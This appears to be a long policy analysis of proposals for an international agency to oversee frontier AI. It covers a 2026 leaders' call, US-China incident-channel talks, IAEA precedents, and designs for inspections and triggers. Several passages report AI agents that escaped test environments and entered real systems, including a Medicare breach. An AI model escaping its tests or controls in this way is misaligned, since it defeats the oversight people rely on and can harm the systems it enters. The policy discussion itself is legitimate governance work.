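On 21 September 2026, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a short appeal in New York, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Støre compared the institution they had in mind to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The governments that signed the appeal have endorsed much of what a limited agency would do. The United States and China have not signed, and most of what they have agreed to covers only the two of them.

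### The leaders' call

After noting that AI systems have recently got round test safeguards and entered real-world systems, the leaders make three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
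3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The official list of 21 September has 22 names. Eleven European countries are on it: Norway, Finland (both its president and its prime minister), Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Ireland, the Netherlands, Germany, Spain and Moldova. The other countries are Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Press lists differ on France, but the official list does not include it. The United States, China and Britain are also missing, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Other leaders can still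 add their names.

The text explicitly includes two of the limited agency's functions, incident reporting and standards. It also includes "verification", which would cover inspections if it means visits to check that developers follow a standard. But it could instead mean checking that states obey a cap on training, and the leaders have not said which they intend. They do not mention emergency response, though a meeting of states after a dangerous advance would come close to it.

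That power to convene goes beyond the IAEA's safety work. It would not let the institution delay a model, since a meeting can end without a decision, and it depends on someone reporting that a model has crossed the threshold. If the threshold were the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help, the developer would probably find out first and its government second. Neither would be keen to tell rivals, so the meeting might happen only after the model was on sale.

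"Mandatory" testing is also ambiguous, because it could mean a duty to test and publish the result, which is a process standard, or a duty to pass before release, which is a licence. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes the institution's future standards as binding, a word the official text does not use. In the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Støre adds that the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. He and Stubb did not include a limit on pace in the call itself, which probably made it easier for 20 other leaders to sign.

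Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks this approach is too slow because he expects a global agreement to take years while companies carry on as before, cash.ch reports. He wants existing European law and laws against hacking enforced now, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. His point about time is good, and the EU has powers it has barely used. Enforcing hacking laws in the United States is harder because US computer crime law requires intent.

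### Washington: voluntary audits and no brakes

Eight days after the call, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". He promised to put someone in charge of the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

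An external auditor could check some of the same things as a foreign review team. But under the reported terms, other governments do not receive the results, and a company can leave without a legal penalty. The accord does make it harder for Washington to oppose a limited agency on the grounds that outsiders should not look inside frontier companies, since it has now accepted in principle that they should.

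Trump has been much firmer in opposing limits on AI. CBS News and the Associated Press report that he vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, three days after saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts warn of wider risks* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that developers should be liable for what their agents do and says that the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to".

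In November Trump sounded more open. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if the rules would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for *The Epoch Times*. He also announced some "joint guardrails" with China but did not explain them. This is consistent with his earlier position if he objects to a body he doesn't control. If so, he would more readily accept a rule that he and Xi had chosen than the same rule from a UN agency.

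Not every American politician agrees with the administration. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her position is close to the MIRI draft and goes much further than any government discussed here has gone.

### China: the UN and an organisation of its own

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, three years before the leaders' call, China supported discussions within the UN on creating an international institution. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 covers some of the functions of a limited agency, including a system for testing AI risks, the sharing of information about threats, and emergency response. Neither document offers to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

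Premier Li Qiang presented the 2025 plan at an annual conference in Shanghai, where he also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in the city. Its main purposes would be development and cooperation. At the following year's conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

China's main complaint is about exclusion. On 16 November, a journalist asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should divide the field by ideology or form closed groups, according to China News Service. China would see Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement as such a group, but a limited agency open to every country would avoid this objection, at least on paper.

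China has not signed the leaders' call, even though the call's third demand resembles China's 2023 position. It may object to the word "verification", or to having less influence over an institution designed by Nordic governments and American allies than it would have over one based in Shanghai.

### The incident channel

During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The first round took place in the United States in September. According to China's commerce ministry, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue, which is part of the two countries' trade talks.

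At the Washington summit that followed, Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical apart from the American term "super intelligence". The subjects are "risks and benefits", and neither account mentions a limit on development. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi talked instead about keeping AI under human control.

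Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he had not said whether the channel was working yet.

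The agreement leaves out most of what makes the 1986 nuclear notification convention usable. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

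American specialists differ on what would prompt an alert between the United States and China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests an alert when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's trigger, but not Chan's, the United States would have to report an agent that broke into a Chinese company and did no damage. Triolo's version would produce far more useful warnings, but it would also reveal more about American models.

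Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. The channel is better suited to accidents, but the affected government cannot easily tell which it is facing. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, worries about one country's agents getting into the other's sensitive infrastructure, because it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A quick call to share the developer's name and the agents' logs might convince the other government, provided the logs were genuine.

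Triolo also thinks both governments first need laws that make large AI companies report serious incidents to them. China is closer to this than the United States. Since November 2025, its network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, though those rules were not designed for runaway AI agents. The United States has no equivalent federal rule for frontier developers.

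Even if the channel works well, it will serve only two countries. It would not have helped the Australian government, which waited 84 days to hear about the Medicare breach. An agency with many members could pass a warning to all of them, though the two powers may tell each other more than they would tell an agency.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

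VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. As Bessent described it, the commitment limits how armed forces use AI. It would still let them train any model they liked, and neither side has offered a way to check compliance.

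The United States and China have kept competing throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier because they were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

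The two governments set 27 November for their next round of talks, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese business magazine Caixin that they next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would move the talks from incidents to standards. Bessent's exchange of testing practices is a start, but each country could learn about the other's methods and still keep its own.

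### Europe, Russia and the developing countries

Von der Leyen signed a call to explore a new institution, but two weeks later her technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. From Brussels' point of view, the two positions can be compatible. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission restrict a general-purpose model in the European market or have it withdrawn, a frontier control that no international agency is likely to get soon. But that power applies only in the EU, so a company could still train the model in Texas or Hangzhou.

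The EU therefore needs an agency more for information about developers in other countries than for its own market. It may also prefer other countries to copy the AI Act. Common international standards could be weaker than the European ones, and companies would then press Brussels to relax its own.

Russia has not signed the call. Vadim Kozyulin has expressed doubts about an IAEA for AI, but he is a scholar at a foreign ministry academy, so his opinion is weak evidence of government policy. Russia has no company at the AI frontier, so its consent matters much less than it did for nuclear safeguards. It could still use its Security Council veto to protect a partner, as it did for Syria.

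Many developing countries worry instead that they will get neither the benefits of AI nor a say in the rules. The leaders' call reflects this in its second demand and in a promise not to widen the gap between countries. India also made access to AI a main theme of the summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026.

The IAEA handled a similar problem by offering technical help along with its checks, and most of its members had no power reactors when they joined. An AI agency limited to four functions would have less to offer. A country with no frontier developer has nothing to inspect and few incidents to report. It could still be harmed, so it would benefit from warnings, emergency help and trained evaluators who could test a foreign model in local languages before a ministry bought it. If the agency provides none of this, such countries will probably find China's partnerships more attractive.

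### The UN meetings

A future agency would most likely build on the UN's existing work. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other groups. The panel's 40 members summarise research in an annual report but cannot use it to prescribe policy. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

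The United States opposed even this, voting against the panel's members when the General Assembly approved them in February 2026. The vote was 117 to two, with Paraguay the only other country against. China and most American allies voted in favour. That vote is better evidence of how the United States would vote on a UN agency than Trump's remarks about reasonable regulation.

On the day Stubb and Støre launched their call, the panel published a brief on AI safety and the risk of losing human control. Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the call and the brief and encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to work with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel could one day help define capability thresholds, since its members do not work for the governments that would have to respond. But it can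 only assess the research that companies and others let it see.

Two days later, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council on the dangers of AI. The Council can impose binding duties on every UN member unless a permanent member vetoes them, but the briefing did not commit it to any action.

The General Assembly is due to hold an informal plenary on 15 December 2026, and the Global Dialogue is due to meet in New York in May 2027. Neither meeting can create an agency, but the Assembly could open negotiations on one by majority vote because no country has a veto there. Supporters could get a treaty written over American objections, but they could not make American companies hand over logs or models.

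### Where each side stands

In the table, "supported" means a government has publicly endorsed the function, even if only in its own law or with one partner. "Tolerated" means it accepts a voluntary or much weaker version. "Refused" means its leaders have rejected the function. "Unstated" means the named source contains no clear position on it. The EU has its own column because its law goes further than the call that von der Leyen signed.

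| | United States | China | EU | Signatories of the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Supported, with China: ChinaTechNews | Supported, with the US: commerce ministry | Supported: AI Act, Article 55 | Supported: leaders' call |
| Standards | Tolerated, as an exchange of practices: ChinaTechNews | Supported: 2025 action plan | Supported: AI Act and code of practice | Supported: leaders' call |
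| Inspections | Tolerated, as voluntary audits: White House Accord | Unstated: 2025 action plan | Supported, by its own AI Office: AI Act, Article 92 | Supported, if "verification" includes visits: leaders' call |
| Emergency response | Tolerated, as alerts only: ChinaTechNews | Supported: 2025 action plan | Unstated: AI Act | Unstated, apart from convening states: leaders' call |
| Caps on training | Refused: VOA | Unstated: 2025 action plan | Unstated: AI Act | Unstated: leaders' call |
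| International licences or power to block a release | Refused: VOA | Unstated: 2025 action plan | Unstated internationally; supported in its own market: AI Act, Article 93 | Unstated; mandatory tests only: leaders' call |
| Denial of advanced chips | Supported, as its own policy: The Straits Times | Refused, as part of its objection to closed groups: China News Service | Unstated: AI Act | Unstated: leaders' call |
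| Ban on superintelligence | Refused: VOA | Unstated: 2025 action plan | Unstated: AI Act | Unstated: leaders' call |

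## Whether a limited agency could grow, or would delay stricter rules

Governments that want frontier controls cannot get them now, because the United States refuses and China has not offered any. Some may settle for a limited agency in the hope that it will gain powers later. Belfield thinks such institutions tend to grow. He calls progress so far "incremental and evolutionary", and expects the first structures to create their own pressure to close loopholes and stop countries from free-riding.

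The main argument for starting small is that a limited agency would build experience that stricter rules would need. A government considering a cap on training wants to know whether it could catch a rival cheating. Inspectors who had counted chips for three years at a few volunteer data centres could tell it how often their counts were wrong. Duty officers who had handled dozens of minor incidents together would know whose logs to trust. Companies that already filed reports would have the staff and software to file more, and might lobby for rules that imposed the same expense on their competitors.

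All this makes a strict agreement easier to negotiate and check, but it doesn't give governments a reason to want one. In the IAEA's history, that reason usually came from outside the agency.

### How the IAEA's powers grew

David Fischer, a South African diplomat, helped draft the IAEA's Statute and worked at the agency until 1982. He recalls in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the agency, and that in 1957 it had no prospect of carrying out any of them soon. The French governor reportedly called the whole enterprise premature.

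In January 1959 the IAEA's Board approved its first safeguards agreement, for a small Japanese reactor, over vigorous opposition. According to Fischer's *Nuclear Safeguards* (2007), the Soviet Union compared safeguards to a "spider's web" for trapping developing countries. The first general rules, *The Agency's Safeguards* (IAEA, 1961), covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, about a thirtieth of a large modern reactor's. Inspectors had to give a week's notice of a routine visit, and the host government chose which airport and roads they used.

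In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to support IAEA safeguards. Fischer attributes this to better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis, a quarrel with China and, above all, worry about West Germany's nuclear programme. The United States was also transferring the checks on many of its nuclear exports to the IAEA. By 1968 the rules covered almost every type of nuclear plant. Fischer does not suggest that the agency's good work had persuaded any government to change its position.

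Fear of West Germany was also a major reason for the NPT and its comprehensive checks. The agency's existence did help here, because it had what Fischer calls a "tested verification system", and the Board could therefore approve comprehensive rules in 1971, a year after the treaty took effect. West Germany and Japan feared industrial espionage, so the rules normally limited inspectors to agreed points in plants that a state had declared. The treaty also gave West Germany a practical reason to join, because the United States could no longer legally supply fuel for West German reactors until West Germany joined.

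For the next twenty years the agency's inspection powers hardly changed, even though India tested a nuclear device in 1974. According to *IAEA and International Safeguards*, the plutonium came from facilities outside IAEA safeguards, while inspectors were checking other facilities in India. The main supplier states responded by forming their own group to restrict exports rather than by giving the agency more power.

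After Chernobyl, governments turned to the IAEA and adopted the two accident conventions within five months. Chatham House attributes this partly to the shock of the accident and partly to the IAEA, which gave governments a place to negotiate. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on the subjects of both conventions in 1984 and 1985, so the negotiators had existing texts to work from.

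The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Approves '93+2' Protocol; Awaits Adoption by Member-States* called it the first major expansion of the IAEA's inspection powers in 25 years. The IAEA and its members spent five years reviewing the old system. The formal negotiation was then quick because IAEA staff had prepared a fairly complete draft, according to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that some states accept the protocol because other countries require it for nuclear cooperation.

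In each case, something outside the agency made governments want stronger checks. Experienced inspectors, a meeting place and drafts then helped governments act sooner. An AI agency that relied on its good work to win new powers might wait 20 years, as the IAEA did from 1971 to 1991.

### False assurance and delay

An inspection can mislead people who think it covered more than it did. Before 1991, Iraq appeared to other governments to be passing its inspections, but those inspections had left its secret nuclear programme "virtually undetected" (Congressional Research Service, 2017). An AI company could similarly pass a review of one test environment and advertise itself as internationally inspected. A parliament might then drop a licensing bill because the agency seemed to be dealing with the problem.

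The agency could reduce this danger by starting every report with a list of what its inspectors did not see. Without an agency, governments would often have only the company's own account, which can mislead them just as badly. But the list will not stop a minister from quoting only the favourable findings. Iraq's case is also less reassuring than the later reform makes it seem, because inspectors found the programme only after Iraq had lost a war.

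The history of nuclear test bans is better evidence that a modest measure can delay a strict one. The 1963 treaty moved American and Soviet tests underground, which reduced the fallout and public alarm about it. The two countries then carried out more tests than they had before the treaty, and states did not adopt a complete ban for another 33 years. But a complete ban may not have been possible in 1963, because the Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

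A limited AI agency can delay a cap on training only if governments would otherwise have agreed to one. They would not agree to one now, so the agency would probably cause little delay. It would cause more if the US or Chinese government became seriously interested in limits, because opponents could then point to the agency and ask for more time to see how it worked.

### AlgorithmWatch's case for enforcing the law first

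AlgorithmWatch objected to the Nordic leaders' call, saying that governments should enforce existing law instead of spending years on a treaty. That objection applies to a limited agency too. According to cash.ch, AlgorithmWatch's director, Matthias Spielkamp, thinks politicians have misunderstood the problem, because people are losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology. AlgorithmWatch also argues that too much attention to superintelligence weakens AI governance.

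The incidents of 2026 partly fit his diagnosis. A testing partner left an environment online by mistake, and OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia what its agent had done. A large fine would give any company a reason to avoid such mistakes and report incidents sooner, but it would not help engineers predict what an agent will do, a problem they also need to solve.

Different people can handle enforcement and diplomacy. The EU's AI Office can investigate OpenAI while diplomats in New York discuss an agency, and a successful case would reveal logs and internal messages that the agency could learn from. But EU law protects the EU, so it gave Australia no right to a warning about Medicare.

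Prison terms for executives could also make companies less willing to report their mistakes. Aviation addresses this by separating accident investigation from punishment. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation explains that investigators try to establish what happened and prevent a repeat, without assigning blame. Regulators can still punish gross negligence. An AI agency could adopt the same division, with courts using evidence they obtained themselves.

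### Capture by the companies

An agency could also come to depend on the firms it watches, as Britain's AISI depends on their consent. A firm may not invite back a tester who publishes a harsh report, and staff who hope to work for a laboratory later may be reluctant to embarrass it. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it set up the institute in 2023, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

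Member states could protect the agency by funding it through compulsory contributions and making its inspectors wait a year or two before they join a company they have reviewed. They could also let the agency publish the names of companies that refuse a visit. None of this would close the gap in pay between the agency and the companies, so a small agency might do better to borrow experts from national AI security institutes for a few weeks each, as the IAEA borrows engineers for its reviews of power plants.

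Critics have long seen a conflict between the IAEA's two roles, promoting nuclear technology and checking how it is used. Belfield would give an AI agency the same two roles. A limited agency would not need both, since other organisations can spread the benefits of AI.

### Chatham House's argument about crises

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House doubt that any amount of careful preparation will produce strict rules in normal times. They argue that rapid progress may become politically possible only when a crisis makes the consequences of inaction too serious, though they don't claim a crisis is desirable.

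Chatham House's case studies suggest that a crisis mostly strengthens bodies that already exist. After the 2008 financial crash, governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. The attack led to reforms in Britain but to very little international governance, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared plan.

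This is a good argument for setting up a limited agency before anyone is ready to give it power, but the third case study casts some doubt on it. The World Health Organization was more than seventy years old when Covid-19 appeared, and governments still did not build a strong international system around it. The organization had no means of enforcement, and political conflict had already weakened it. Governments also argued about where the virus came from and whom to blame.

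According to the Chatham House researchers, lasting reform is most likely when the harm falls on all the major powers equally, the cause is clear, people trust the relevant experts, and a suitable institution already exists. They chose the three cases for their differences, so these conditions are closer to a hypothesis than a finding. An AI accident could easily fail to meet the first two. If an American company's AI agents shut down hospitals in China and nowhere else, few Americans would be hurt, and Beijing might suspect an attack. An agency could help most with establishing the cause, by having experts whom both sides already trusted examine the logs.

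If governments wait for a crisis before strengthening the agency, the crisis may also be too large to recover from. People who expect superintelligence to threaten human survival, as MIRI does, cannot assume that anyone will be left to reform the rules afterwards, so for them an agency that becomes strong only after a disaster does not solve the problem.

### One UN agency, a club or several bodies

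Governments could give the four functions to a single UN agency, a club of willing states, or several existing organisations. Three older bodies give some idea of how quickly this can happen. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends the aviation body ICAO as a model, and a former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, points to the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

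| | ICAO | IEA | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion | The expected growth of air travel after the Second World War | The oil embargo of October 1973 | Concern about drug money in the late 1980s |
| Speed | Five weeks of talks in late 1944; in operation by April 1947 | Agreement signed in November 1974 | Set up in July 1989; first 40 recommendations in April 1990 |
| Form | UN agency under a treaty | Club of oil-importing states under a treaty | Club without a treaty |
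| What it could compel at first | A state had to report where its rules differed from the standards | Members had to hold emergency oil stocks and share oil in a severe shortage | Nothing by law; members reviewed one another |
| Later powers | Compulsory audits of states from 1999 | Larger compulsory stocks | Public lists of countries with weak rules from 2000 |

ICAO is the most encouraging precedent for a UN agency. In 1944 the United States wanted open skies, while Britain wanted an authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never fully settled the dispute, and countries negotiated landing rights separately. But the technical committees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. Regroup Playbook suggests a similar split for AI, with safety rules in one open forum and disputes about chips left to smaller groups.

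Speed was less of a problem in 1944 because the United States wanted the organisation, whereas it does not want one for AI. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a multilateral framework by 2027 to manage AI risks, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). But in September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The UN's preference for consensus would also tend to weaken the text of any agreement.

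A club of willing countries can start without those that object. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) also shows that a club can have real influence without a treaty, because banks become wary of countries on its list. It took on terrorist financing within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, an example of how an outside shock can expand the role of a body that is ready for it.

An AI club would need some equivalent of the banks. Without American members, it could not inspect most frontier developers, but its governments could still agree to buy only from companies that report incidents to it. More than 30 countries, including several of the world's larger economies, now back the Nordic leaders' call, so being able to sell to these governments would be worth something to a developer. China would probably see a club of American allies as a closed group, even if the United States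 stayed out.

The third option is already taking shape. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks and none in overall charge. It argues that this would suit AI because different problems need different expertise, each body can choose its own members, and governments can begin without a treaty. The paper also warns of gaps and duplicated work. A country that dislikes one body's rules can move to a friendlier forum or create a rival. Climate policy works roughly this way. In cybersecurity, according to the paper, discord between major powers has led to extreme fragmentation.

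Overlapping bodies are fine for standards, since a developer can follow ISO and EU rules at once. Overlap is much worse in an emergency, when a hospital whose booking system has failed needs one number to call. As the IPS Journal article puts it, "when everyone is in charge, no one is." A sensible compromise would leave standards with the existing organisations and give alerts and incident reports to one small office. That office could begin inside the network of AI security institutes and move to the UN if enough countries wanted it to.

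Such an office would also give governments a body to strengthen later. In a pure regime complex, governments can all agree after an accident that some institution needs more power and still argue for years about which one should get it.

### Choices that would leave room to grow

The founding agreement should set a date for reviewing it. The IAEA's 1961 rules required a general review after two years, and governments gave the FATF temporary mandates until 2019, so they had to keep deciding whether to continue it. AI changes faster than reactors did, so a yearly review would be reasonable at first. Each review should end in a vote on specific powers, because governments can easily postpone a discussion alone.

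Triggers agreed in advance could make the agency's growth depend less on the mood after an accident. The IEA's founders decided that if the group's oil supply fell by 7 per cent, members would have to reduce demand and share oil. The staff would determine whether supply had fallen that far, and the measures would then begin unless a large majority of members voted to stop them. In practice, members have preferred looser joint releases from their stocks, so even a well-drafted trigger may go unused.

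In AI, the trigger could be two control incidents within a year, each involving agents that escaped from tests and entered systems in another country. Every member would then have to admit inspectors to its developers' test environments at short notice. The agency should count reports from victims as well as developers, or a company could avoid the trigger by not reporting an incident. A trigger for a cap on training would be a delayed frontier control, and the United States would see it as one, so a trigger for inspections has a better chance of being accepted.

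Staff should also keep draft agreements ready, as IAEA staff did before 1997. Chatham House recommends drafts made of separate parts, so that governments can choose the parts that fit the crisis.

Membership should stay open to rivals, even those who refuse at first. The Soviet Union joined ICAO only in 1970, and China joined the FATF in 2007. Alan Tan, an aviation law specialist quoted by The Straits Times, thinks AI safeguards are "bound to fail" unless the United States and China take part. West Germany accepted inspections partly because it needed American fuel. Similarly, some importing countries would join the agency sooner if access to chips depended on membership, but China would have good reason to stay out. Governments could reduce this trade-off by putting any chip rules in a separate treaty.

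Voting rules also matter. The OECD's anti-bribery group adopts its assessment of each country by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block the result alone. The same rule would have solved one problem in the MIRI draft, which let either superpower veto a finding against itself.

Finally, the agreement should say that its standards are a minimum and do not replace stricter national law. By the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. All the agreements required safeguards, and the United States did much of the early checking itself. It began to transfer that work in the mid-1960s, when the IAEA could do it. The EU should likewise keep its power to withdraw a dangerous model from its market until an international agency can do the same.
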